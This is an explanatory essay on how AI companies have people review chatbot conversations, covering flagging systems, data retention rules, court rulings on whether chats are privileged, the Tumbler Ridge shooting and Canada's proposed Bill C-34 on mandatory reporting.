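# Human Review of AI Conversations and the Candor of Users

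## How a person comes to read a chatbot conversation

Companies that run AI chatbots keep what their users type, scan it with software and have employees or contractors read some of it. This reading is usually called human review. The companies want to catch planned violence and other misuse, find faults in their models and improve the answers. Users tell chatbots things that they hide from friends, doctors and spouses. Candor, which psychologists call self-disclosure, means telling a listener true personal things, including embarrassing, stigmatized or risky ones. People are candid with machines partly because they believe nobody is watching.

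Early on Saturday, September 26, 2026, according to her arrest report, a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next night she wrote that she had gotten a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and a team of people read them and told the police, who arrested her at home. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the sheriff, she later said she used AI like a "diary". Anthropic has not commented publicly, so what outsiders know about how the company's review process worked in this case comes from investigators. TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026) relies on the same arrest report.

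People write in diaries about things they don't intend to do. A sheriff's office would still want to hear about a stranger who names it as a target and mentions a new gun. If the stranger had expected a reader, she might have written nothing, and there would have been no warning.

### From the message to the reader

When a user sends a message to a chatbot, the device encrypts it and sends it to the company's servers, which decrypt it so that the model can compute a reply. The company normally stores the message and reply in the user's account so that the user can continue the conversation later. End-to-end encryption prevents a messaging company from reading a conversation because only the two people talking hold the keys, but a chatbot company can read the user's messages because it is the other party to the conversation.

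OpenAI has published the order of the next steps for ChatGPT in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026). The document starts with the model, which OpenAI trains to refuse requests that would help someone carry out violence, while still answering historical, educational or preventive questions about it. The model can refuse a request without any person learning of it. Separate detection systems, which look at both what users write and how they behave, are used to bring in people.

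These systems are of several kinds. A classifier labels text, for instance as a possible threat. It typically gives each message a score and raises an alarm above a threshold the company chooses. Hash-matching reduces a file to a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known illegal files, so it recognizes copies but misses anything new. Blocklists catch fixed terms. OpenAI also uses reasoning models, language models that work through a problem before they answer. Unlike a blocklist, these can weigh a sentence against the rest of a conversation. This matters because some warning signs build up over a long conversation, or over several, without any single message that would alarm anyone. The Florida investigators wrote in an arrest report that Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content. That sounds closer to a blocklist, but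 an arrest report is weak evidence of how a company's software works.

A person opens a conversation when one of these systems marks it for further attention, which makes it a flagged conversation. A person can also come to read a conversation without a scan, because OpenAI also acts on reports from users and notices from outsiders, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*.

The first person to read a flagged conversation is one of what OpenAI calls its "trained personnel". They work in secure systems, with limited access to user information and under duties of confidentiality. OpenAI does not specify whether they are employees or contractors. Because software can detect a worrying message but miss the intent behind it, OpenAI has them read the surrounding conversation and consider any relevant patterns in the user's behavior over time. Reading this context protects a novelist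 whose villain plans a bombing, but it also means that one line about a gun can lead a stranger to read much of what a user confided about unrelated matters.

The reviewer may dismiss or deprioritize the case as low risk, find that the user broke the rules, or escalate it for closer review. For a serious breach, OpenAI disables the account, bans any others the same person holds and tries to block new ones. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI committed to improving its system for detecting repeat violators. If a banned user appeals, the company reviews the case again. Most enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only the company and the user.

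A limited number of cases reach a second, deeper investigation. Staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioral experts help with the difficult ones. If the conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. Such a report, which the company chooses to make without a court order, is called a referral. OpenAI describes its criteria as flexible, since someone planning an attack may never type the target, the means or the date. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), OpenAI decided against a referral in June 2025, when about a dozen employees reviewed the account of the future Tumbler Ridge school shooter and leaders overruled those who wanted to alert the authorities.

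OpenAI handles danger to oneself differently. ChatGPT shows crisis lines and urges the user toward professionals or trusted people. Where a parent and a teenager have linked their accounts, OpenAI may notify the parent if its system and its reviewers detect signs of acute distress. The parent gets only what is necessary to support the child and never sees the conversation. In April 2026 the company was also about to let adults name a trusted contact for similar alerts. OpenAI distinguished between the two dangers before it added these features. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* summarizes an August 2025 blog post in which OpenAI confirmed that threats of serious harm to others go to human reviewers. In the same post, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

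Outsiders cannot easily judge how quickly this process moves. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an earlier Anthropic case that The San Francisco Standard reported from a police report. On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a user claimed to Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at nine the following Tuesday morning, more than three and a half days later, and banned the account. The man told the newspaper that he had been joking, and as of September 4 he had not been arrested or charged. The message may have waited over the weekend for a reader, or readers may have spent the weekend deciding what to do. A spokesperson's statement to the newspaper that this was "our safeguards process working as intended" is consistent with either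 explanation.

### Readers who are not looking for threats

Besides reading conversations for enforcement, companies pay people to rate them for quality. A rater compares two answers, marks the better one and notes errors, and the company uses those judgments to train and test its models. Ordinary conversations suit this work better than suspicious ones. Contractors do much of the rating, and the public has tended to learn about it from the press.

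Human review of chatbot conversations has a precedent in voice assistants. In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that Amazon employed thousands of people around the world, some of them contractors, to listen to Alexa recordings and correct the assistant's understanding of speech. That July the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than a thousand Google Assistant recordings through a contractor, and The Guardian reported that contractors who graded Apple's Siri overheard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex. Apple suspended the grading and later required users' consent for it. In August 2025 Business Insider reported that contract workers who rated conversations with Meta's AI had seen users' names, phone numbers and selfies alongside intimate chats. All of these workers came across private information while checking whether a machine had heard correctly or used the right tone, not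 while looking for danger.

Engineers also read conversations, because a model's faults often show up only in real use. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three bugs that had made Claude's answers worse for some weeks. Its privacy controls limit when engineers can look at users' conversations, especially those that nobody has sent in as feedback. The company explained that these limits protected users but also kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs, which slowed the repair.

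Finally, a state or a court can demand conversations. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for content, 620 for other data, and 28 emergency requests from January to June 2026. In the same six months, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for suspected child sexual exploitation. US law requires online providers to report apparent child abuse material once they know of it, so these reports fall between a legal demand and a voluntary disclosure. What users type or upload leaves the company far more often through these reports than through government orders, since the reports outnumber government requests for content by more than 800 to one.

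Civil lawsuits can expose more people's conversations than police requests. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a judge in 2025 ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted, and later to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Presumably few of those users had any connection to the dispute.

Whether users can refuse to have their conversations read depends on the purpose. Training is the easiest to opt out of. OpenAI has long offered a setting that excludes a user's chats from training, and in late August 2025 Anthropic began asking its consumer users to choose whether to allow it. Clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button can undo part of that choice, because it sends the conversation to the company along with the rating. Ordinary accounts have no setting to opt out of review for policy enforcement, and a court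 can order disclosure without anyone's consent. Conversations are only sure to be safe from a legal demand if the company doesn't store them.

### Published rules on storage and disclosure

The rules that large companies had published by the end of 2025 differ in how long a conversation remains available to a reader. OpenAI scheduled deleted chats for erasure within thirty days, along with "temporary" chats, which never enter a user's history. Anthropic kept conversations for up to five years if the user allowed training on them, and kept its earlier thirty-day period for users who declined. Separate limits applied to conversations that its systems had flagged as violations. Anthropic could keep these for up to two years, and the classifier scores attached to them for up to seven.

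Google deleted activity in Gemini, its chatbot, after eighteen months by default. Once a human reviewer had seen a chat, Google could keep it for up to three years, separated from the user's account, even if the user had deleted the original. Google also warned users, more bluntly than most companies do, not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. Meta reserved the right in its AI terms to review conversations by machine or by hand. Under their rules, Google and Anthropic could keep a conversation longer than others if a person had read it or a machine had flagged it, and such conversations are likely to include some that users would most like deleted.

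Business customers get different terms. By default, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not train their models on what a company's staff type into the paid workplace versions. Some customers who connect their own software to a model can also arrange for zero data retention, which means the provider does not store messages after answering them, so a reviewer has little or nothing to read. As a result, a law firm's contract drafts may be better protected than a teenager's account of an eating disorder.

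Companion apps, which are chatbots sold as a friend, partner or confidant, invite more intimate talk than workplace tools do, but their published privacy rules have sometimes fallen short. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, five million euros, partly because it judged the app's privacy notice inadequate.

The two companies with recent published wording set different conditions for reports to the police. Constantin notes that Anthropic's privacy policy, which took effect on September 10, 2026, lets the company share personal data with law enforcement when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". On its face, that is broader than OpenAI's standard of an imminent and credible risk to others, because it covers damage to property and doesn't require the harm to be imminent.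 But a privacy policy sets out what a company may do, and lawyers tend to draft such permissions broadly, whereas OpenAI's April statement describes its practice. Anthropic's staff may apply a test as strict as OpenAI's, or a stricter one.

*AI Accomplices?* examines what Anthropic, Meta and Baidu, the Chinese company behind Ernie Bot, tell the public about their approach to violent content. Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University and Michael Moreno, formerly a researcher there, published it in November 2026 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Meta is a special case because it has released its Llama models for anyone to download. When somebody runs one on private hardware, Meta has no conversation to scan or account to ban.

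Brinsa, a business founder who writes about chatbot failures, says his paper tries to trace how a flagged conversation reaches a human reader and then the police. He objects that Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do but not who decides, how fast, or against what threshold. Outsiders also cannot learn what happens to the conversations that reviewers read and dismiss. He does not argue that Anthropic should have kept quiet in Florida or San Francisco. In its April statement, OpenAI partly explains how it makes such decisions, citing its trained reviewers, structured criteria and outside experts. The statement lists dismissal as a possible outcome but gives no figure for how many conversations staff open and find harmless.

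## The case for conversations that no person reads

People who object to all human review believe the damage comes from users knowing that a stranger might read what they write. They therefore have little interest in better-trained reviewers or a published count of dismissed cases.

1. People need somewhere to say things that they cannot say to anyone they know.
2. Many of them stop saying these things once they think a person may read them.
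3. Those who most need help tend to stop first, because they have the most to lose.
4. Once a company stores a conversation, a court can demand it, a hacker can steal it and the company can misuse it.
5. So companies should run chatbots in such a way that no person reads the conversations.

This argument is partly about what users believe and partly about what a company stores. Users who didn't trust a company would write guarded messages even if it read nothing, and secret review wouldn't affect candor until somebody found out. A promise not to read conversations also doesn't protect stored ones from a subpoena, so anyone who accepts the argument has to care about what the company stores as well as whether its staff read it.

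The need is the easiest part of the case to document. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 American adults who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. One could not afford $200 for therapy, or even an online service's reduced rate. Another felt "no shame or judgment" with the chatbot but felt judged by real people, even while accepting that they weren't judging. Others did not want to wear out their friends.

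The study gives less support to the claim that fear of a reader drives people away from chatbots. Participants worried about their data but kept using chatbots, which the researchers attribute to a lack of better options. They may still have held things back. The researchers also recruited only people who already confided in chatbots, which excluded anyone whom the thought of a reader had put off entirely. Experiments that vary whether people believe they are being watched test the claim more directly.

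The claim that the neediest users fall silent first is inferred from their motives. A user who complains about a bad day at work loses little if a reviewer sees it. A father who is afraid of what he might do to his son could lose custody of him, so he has a stronger reason to keep quiet. Someone planning an attack also has a stronger reason, which is a problem for companies that read conversations to find such people.

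### Who wants the readers gone

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has helped popularize the idea of confidential AI conversations, though he has not called for an end to human review. In a 2024 interview with The Atlantic about a health-coaching venture, he noted that doctors and lawyers have privileges and AI has none, "but maybe there should be", as Business Insider reported. In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the order to preserve deleted chats, he wrote that "talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". White (2025) attacks Altman's posts in *The “AI Privilege” Delusion*, arguing that software in a data center is not a being of any kind. On a podcast that summer, according to Quartz, Altman said that young people especially use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach, and he called it "very screwed up" that a lawsuit could force OpenAI to produce what they had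 said.

Altman's worry here is about courts and opposing lawyers, not OpenAI's own reviewers. Al-Sibai, in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, thought that the company's referrals to the police seemed to contradict his call for privacy. The two are consistent if OpenAI takes the therapist's place in the comparison, since a therapist hears everything and may sometimes call the police. But that is an argument for a discreet reader rather than no reader. OpenAI also had its own interest in a privilege, which would probably have helped it resist The New York Times's demand for users' chats.

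Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messaging app Signal, wants to keep the company out as well. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot* explains that his chatbot, Confer, encrypts conversations with a key that the user's own device generates and stores. The foundation covered Confer in a newsletter of security tips for people who have sources to protect. Reporters and lawyers who fear that someone will read their conversations may be protecting other people's secrets. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender whom Al-Sibai quotes, pointed out that criminal defense lawyers often write about crimes, so an AI that might report their queries would be a problem for them.

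Some civil libertarians are angry at the companies, but Ari Cohn of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, told OpenAI's critics that they had brought its police referrals on themselves. He saw the referrals as the predictable response to lawsuits and press campaigns that blamed the company for what unwell users did.

Lawyers and legislators have mostly discussed protections against disclosure in court. Peter Swire, a privacy scholar, would consider privilege only in "limited circumstances", where a chatbot clearly announces that it is acting as a doctor or lawyer, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*. A bill before the Arizona House of Representatives, *artificial intelligence; privileged communications* (2026), would require no announcement. The one-sentence bill would make a person's communication with an AI privileged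 if the same request for advice to a human professional would have been. Its sponsor, the attorney Alexander Kolodin, argued that good medical or legal advice takes "a full and frank conversation", including about things the person did wrong, according to Sievers (2026) in *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can’t keep pace*. A House committee approved the bill 6–0 in February 2026, and it then went to a state Senate committee. Kolodin wanted judges to work out the details through case law, though there would be many because a user can ask for medical, legal and cooking advice within ten minutes.

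### *Jaffee v. Redmond*

These proposals borrow from legal privilege, a rule that keeps certain confidential communications out of court evidence. The most useful precedent for chatbots is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). In June 1991 Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Illinois, shot and killed Ricky Allen, who she believed was about to stab another man. She then had about 50 counseling sessions with Karen Beyer, a licensed clinical social worker. Allen's estate sued and asked for Beyer's notes. The trial judge ordered the two women to hand them over, and when they refused, he told the jurors they could presume the notes were unfavorable to Redmond. The jury awarded the estate $545,000. An appeals court reversed the judgment, and the Supreme Court agreed with it, 7–2, recognizing a psychotherapist privilege in federal courts.

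Justice John Paul Stevens argued in his opinion that effective psychotherapy depends on confidentiality. A physician can often work from an examination and test results, he wrote, but a psychotherapist needs the patient to speak frankly about memories, emotions and fears. Because exposing these could embarrass or disgrace the patient, "the mere possibility of disclosure" may keep the necessary trust from developing. Stevens also thought that courts would lose little by recognizing the privilege, because without it patients would not make the damaging admissions that the other side hopes to find.

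The appeals court had wanted judges to weigh each patient's privacy against the need for evidence. The Supreme Court rejected this, because a patient has to know before speaking whether the conversation will stay confidential. It also extended the privilege to social workers, whose clients often include people who could not afford a psychiatrist.

Defenders of private chatbots can make nearly all of the same argument. Chatbot users also talk about disgraceful things, often because they can't afford a therapist, and they have to guess how a company will apply its rules. The point about evidence applies to human review too, since a reviewer can't find a threat that the user never typed.

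Justice Antonin Scalia dissented. For most of history, he wrote, people worked out their troubles with parents, siblings, best friends and bartenders, and no court gave any of them a privilege. He asked how many patients hold back because they fear a lawsuit, and noted that psychotherapy had thrived before the privilege existed. He thought it fair that a person who wants the benefits of telling the truth should accept the consequences. Scalia had a point about the evidence, because the majority referred to studies in professional associations' briefs but gave no estimate of how many patients would hold back. His comparison with bartenders is less persuasive for chatbots, because no company keeps a transcript of what a man tells his bartender.

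### What courts have decided about chat records

American courts have so far considered whether existing protections extend to chatbots, and have reached different answers. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, the company's duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended in September 2025, but the dispute over the sample of 20 million conversations continued. In a ruling on January 5, 2026, the court gave users' privacy limited weight because they had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, which keeps them in the normal course of business. On that reasoning, storing a conversation creates a record and also weakens the user's claim to keep it private.

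The quotation comes from *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), the ruling that alarmed lawyers most. Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was the target of an investigation, he used Claude to write reports on his possible defense. His lawyers had not suggested this. The FBI found about 31 such documents when it searched his home. He argued that they were privileged because he had given Claude information from his lawyers and later shared the results with them.

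Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in Manhattan, disagreed. He wrote that Claude is not an attorney, and that this alone settled the claim of attorney-client privilege. He also found that the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected what they typed, used it for training and might disclose it to third parties, including government authorities, even without a subpoena. And he found that Heppner had not been seeking legal advice from Claude, which says it does not give any. Rakoff allowed that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent.

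Another decision from February 2026, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, went the other way on a related protection for material that people prepare for a lawsuit, called work product. According to AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner AI Privilege 2026*, the outcome depended on the litigant representing herself, and on the view that a chatbot is a tool rather than a person. If it is a tool, typing into it tells nobody anything. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* sides with Rakoff, and its title gives the opposing view. The tool theory becomes harder to defend once a company's staff read what users type. A Texas court has since held that privilege did cover a consultation with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute, according to an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes, Gil (2026), in *התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?*

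Public examples of such disputes are still fairly rare. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes a Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years, and adds that the real number is probably higher. In one case, a teenager known as R.K.C. sued four social media companies over harm to his mental health. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, which included a question about what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. R.K.C.'s lawyers said that the messages did not affect the outcome.

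### How far the comparison with therapy holds

A privilege would have kept R.K.C.'s question out of the lawsuit, but people at OpenAI could still have read it, because privilege limits what courts can compel and admit. It therefore doesn't address the concern of someone who holds back because a stranger might read the conversation. Marlinspike's solution is to remove the company's access. After Rakoff's ruling, *AI’s privacy tipping point*, an opinion piece in The Hill, called instead for a "HIPAA for chatbots", named after the federal law that restricts how health care providers use and share patients' records.

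Ira Robbins, a law professor whom Rakoff cites, would also legislate. In *Against an AI Privilege*, he accepts that vulnerable people may hold back, but wants to protect them with short storage periods, consent before training on sensitive conversations, and emergency disclosure under a judge's supervision. Some states are considering some of these protections. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) lists bills that limit data sharing in Florida, New York and Utah, and bills that restrict training data in Tennessee, Virginia and Vermont. Such limits can still leave a company free to read conversations for its own enforcement.

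Encryption might also help a user in court. Rakoff found no confidentiality partly because of what Anthropic's policy allowed it to do with the chats, and a company that cannot read its users' chats has little use for such a policy. But encryption would not have helped Heppner, because Claude still would not have been his lawyer and the FBI took the documents from his house.

Robbins's main objection is that privileges protect relationships. A therapist has training, a license to lose and an enforceable duty of secrecy, whereas a chatbot has none of these, and its maker can rewrite the terms of service. Scalia made a similar complaint about social workers' thin training in his *Jaffee* dissent. The majority noted that all 50 states regulated social workers by then, so the decision offers little support for unlicensed listeners. Opponents of human review can reply that employees who never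 receive a confidence don't need a license to keep it. That addresses secrecy but not the quality of the help. Robbins fears that a privilege would hide a chatbot's bad advice from courts and regulators. A harmed user could waive the privilege, as a therapy patient can, and hand over her own chats, but a fault that shows up only across thousands of users would be harder to find.

He also observes that a handwritten diary gets no privilege, so a privilege for chatbots would protect typed thoughts better than the same thoughts on paper. Opponents of human review can agree if they want only to stop the company's reviewers from reading conversations, because a diary already provides that much privacy. Police with a warrant can take a diary, but the company that sold the notebook never reads it.

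Therapists and chatbot companies both make money when people talk, but a chatbot company can also train its models on what they say, and it gains when users keep coming back. Vecchione and colleagues argue that constant validation and the lack of natural stopping points deepen users' reliance. Robbins worries that companies would use a privilege to sell a "confidential therapist" and draw people away from human care. For Marlinspike's side, this is another reason to prevent the company from reading conversations, since it then couldn't train on them. But the company could still build a flattering chatbot and charge a monthly fee for it.

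The comparison is weakest on threats. In many places therapists have a duty to warn, a legal duty to act when a client seriously threatens someone. The Supreme Court said in a footnote that the privilege must give way if only a therapist's disclosure can avert serious harm. That exception works because the therapist has heard the threat. If no person reads a conversation, no person can decide to make an exception for it. Defenders can answer that the chatbot may still calm the user or urge him to get help, and that people who expect to be reported will stop confiding, so no one would learn of the threat either way. The cases in Florida and San Francisco show that some people type threats even when companies have said that they may report them. It is much harder to learn how many others now keep such thoughts to themselves, because there is no record of conversations that never took place.

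## The case for human reading of flagged conversations

Some people type threats even after a service has warned them that it may report them to the police, and the company has to decide what those messages mean. Supporters of human review want a person to make that decision. Staff would read only the conversations that software has flagged, and would do so before the company bans a user, calls the police or drops the matter.

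A user who writes "I'm going to kill him when he gets home" may be annoyed about a dented car, drafting a thriller or planning to shoot a violent husband. A classifier that scores the sentence alone will treat all of these users alike, because the difference is in earlier messages or in what an experienced reader would infer. OpenAI gives this as its reason for having staff read the context, but it offers no error rates to support it, and its tools already include reasoning models that can read a whole conversation. This part of the case for human reading will probably weaken as models improve.

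Accountability would be a reason for human review even if software read conversations as well as people do. Wrongly calling the police can do more harm than wrongly refusing a request, because armed officers may arrive at the home of someone in a mental health crisis. Al-Sibai mentions a man whom police killed in 2025 during a delusional episode involving AI, and asks how OpenAI would stop pranksters from impersonating someone and typing threats to get that person's home raided. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, has said that his staff know they may face a decision "that they'll think about for the rest of their lives". An employee who decides to call the police can explain the decision, testify about it or lose a job over it, which an automated system cannot do. But a human decision is accountable only if outsiders can find out who made it.

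A classifier also learns from labeled examples, so it is weakest on new kinds of harm. On New Year's Day 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an American soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He had asked ChatGPT how much explosive he needed and where to buy supplies along his route. SFist's *ChatGPT has now been used in two high profile violent attacks* (2026), which draws on The New York Times, reports that nobody at OpenAI looked for his conversations until after the explosion. SFist guesses that OpenAI began flagging such questions internally in response. If so, a person had to read the conversation before the company knew what its software should look for.

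Companies also need human judgments to check how accurate their software is. To learn how often a classifier raises false alarms, staff have to read a sample of what it flagged and decide which conversations were harmless. Measuring what it misses is far more intrusive, because they have to read conversations it didn't flag. If one in 100,000 of those contained a real plan for violence, staff would have to read about a million to find ten. Human judgments are also imperfect. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that clinicians who graded its models' answers in mental health conversations agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

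### Tumbler Ridge

The mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, is a hard test of the argument for human review. Before the shooting, software flagged the killer's conversations and people read them, but nobody told the police.

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's systems flagged her account and the company banned it. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes a report in The Wall Street Journal. Some saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged senior managers to do so, but OpenAI decided against it. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that the activity had not met the company's threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

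Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI says it did not know about that account until after the shooting (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, wounded about two dozen other people and shot herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after it learned of the attack.

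In April 2026 Sam Altman published a letter in the local newspaper, saying he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police to the banned account. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*.

OpenAI does not dispute the flag, the ban, the decision not to call the police or the second account. The dispute is over who decided not to call and why. Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, accusing them of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. On September 2, students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints in a federal court in San Francisco. According to the plaintiffs, OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team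 concluded that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. In the new complaints, the plaintiffs also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, and that Altman approved.

One complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff thinks is true but cannot yet prove. Kwon told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations played no part in their decisions. He did not say who made the final decision.

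British Columbia's government filed its own suit on September 21. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), relaying The Guardian, reports that the province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The province also accuses Altman and other leaders of overruling the safety team, but it bases this accusation on what OpenAI whistleblowers told the Journal, so the suit does not independently corroborate the newspaper's report.

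*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) also quotes the province's assertion that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That is hard to know. Local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home over mental health concerns and temporarily removed guns from it, so a call might have told them little that was new. Or it might have given them information they lacked, since OpenAI's reviewers presumably didn't know about the guns and the officers didn't know about the chats.

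Opponents of human review can point out that a dozen strangers discussed a teenager's private messages and eight people died anyway. Supporters reply that the readers did their job. If the Journal's account is right, some of them recognized the danger, whereas a system without readers would only have banned the account. The supporters' reply fits the reported facts better, but it means they have to argue for more than reading, because readers can protect people only if someone with the authority to act listens to them.

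The case is also some evidence against the idea that people fall silent once they know the company is watching. Van Rootselaar came back after a ban for violent content, which is about as clear a sign of monitoring as a user can get. In a court filing in December, OpenAI said that she later complained about ChatGPT's newer, more cautious updates and wrote that she would use another AI model, after which her use fell by more than 90 percent. By that account, the updates drove her away after the ban had failed to. If she did move to another service, OpenAI's reviewers could not have seen what she typed there.

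### How OpenAI's rule on calling the police changed

OpenAI publicly described its practice in August 2025, two months after the debate about Van Rootselaar. It restated the rule in April 2026, two months after the shooting, and the wording changed each time.

| When | Danger that leads to a report | What OpenAI does |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025, as a spokeswoman later described it | "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" | Makes no report below this bar |
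| August 2025 post | "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | "may refer it to law enforcement" |
| April 2026 statement | "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | "we notify law enforcement" |

OpenAI's wording changed from "may refer" to a flat statement that it notifies the police, and it dropped the words "serious physical." It still requires imminence. The larger change is in how staff apply the test, because the April criteria allow for a user who never types the target, the means or the date. If reviewers needed all three to settle a debate like the one in June 2025, they would almost never make a report, since few people tell a chatbot their complete plan.

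After a meeting with OpenAI's head of policy in February 2026, Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that the government would act if the company did not make changes quickly. OpenAI then told the government that it was strengthening its referral criteria, as arcanistzed notes in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*. In a letter that month to Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, the company said that under its revised rules it would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI thereby admitted that its old threshold was too high for this case, though it did so with hindsight.

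The April statement still reserves police reports for danger to other people, so the August 2025 post's exclusion of self-harm cases remains in place. These rules are company policy, and OpenAI can change them. On December 7, 2026, it asked the court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert anyone. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, reports that the company denied having the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist" whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. Altman had wanted conversations with AI to have the kind of protection that therapists' patients get, but OpenAI now rejects therapists' corresponding duty to warn. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, had made the opposite point to The New York Times in February, saying that a therapist who knows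 someone will get hurt has to warn them.

OpenAI has a fair point that its reviewers are not therapists. They have never met the user and may not know whether the name on the account is real. A duty to report only the threats that staff have read could also backfire, because a company could avoid it by reading less. Lawmakers who want more reports therefore have to decide whether companies must look for threats as well as report the ones they find.

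### Bill C-34 and mandatory reporting

Canada's government has answered part of that question with *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), introduced on June 10. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate large social media and chatbot services. The Commission would have to issue guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person.

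That is a much lower bar than OpenAI's. The danger does not have to be imminent, and the guidelines would apply to a possible risk, because Canadian courts require only a possibility for reasonable suspicion, but a probability for reasonable belief. If the guidelines had existed in June 2025, the fact that a dozen employees were arguing over whether a user might be planning real violence would have come close to meeting the standard.

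But these are guidelines on when a company "should" notify the police. The bill does not list following them among chatbot operators' duties, although later regulations could impose further measures for users who express an intention to kill. The bill also states that it does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content, and a company that stopped scanning conversations would rarely have grounds to suspect anyone.

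If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to break off immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The user could then decide whether to talk to a person, and the company's staff would not be given a reason to read the conversation. This would do little to stop someone who wants to carry out an attack and does not want help.

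The bill exempts private messages between social media users but has no such exemption for chatbots, so its duties would apply when a teenager confides in a chatbot but not when a teenager messages a friend privately. The difference makes sense if the government is regulating the chatbot's replies, since a friend's replies are not a company's product. It makes less sense for the guidelines on calling the police, which concern what the teenager wrote.

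Companies would also have to publish some information they now keep private. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault explains in *Bill C-34* that operators would have to describe any protocol for alerting the police to serious risks and disclose how often they use it. According to DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, penalties under the bill could reach $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever is greater, and criminal fines for the most serious offences could reach $20 million or 5 percent.

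The bill has moved slowly. On October 23 it was still awaiting debate at second reading, the stage when members of Parliament argue over a bill's principle (Griffin, 2026, *‘Waiting too long’*). On November 19 a pediatrician and other experts were still urging members to pass it (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking*).

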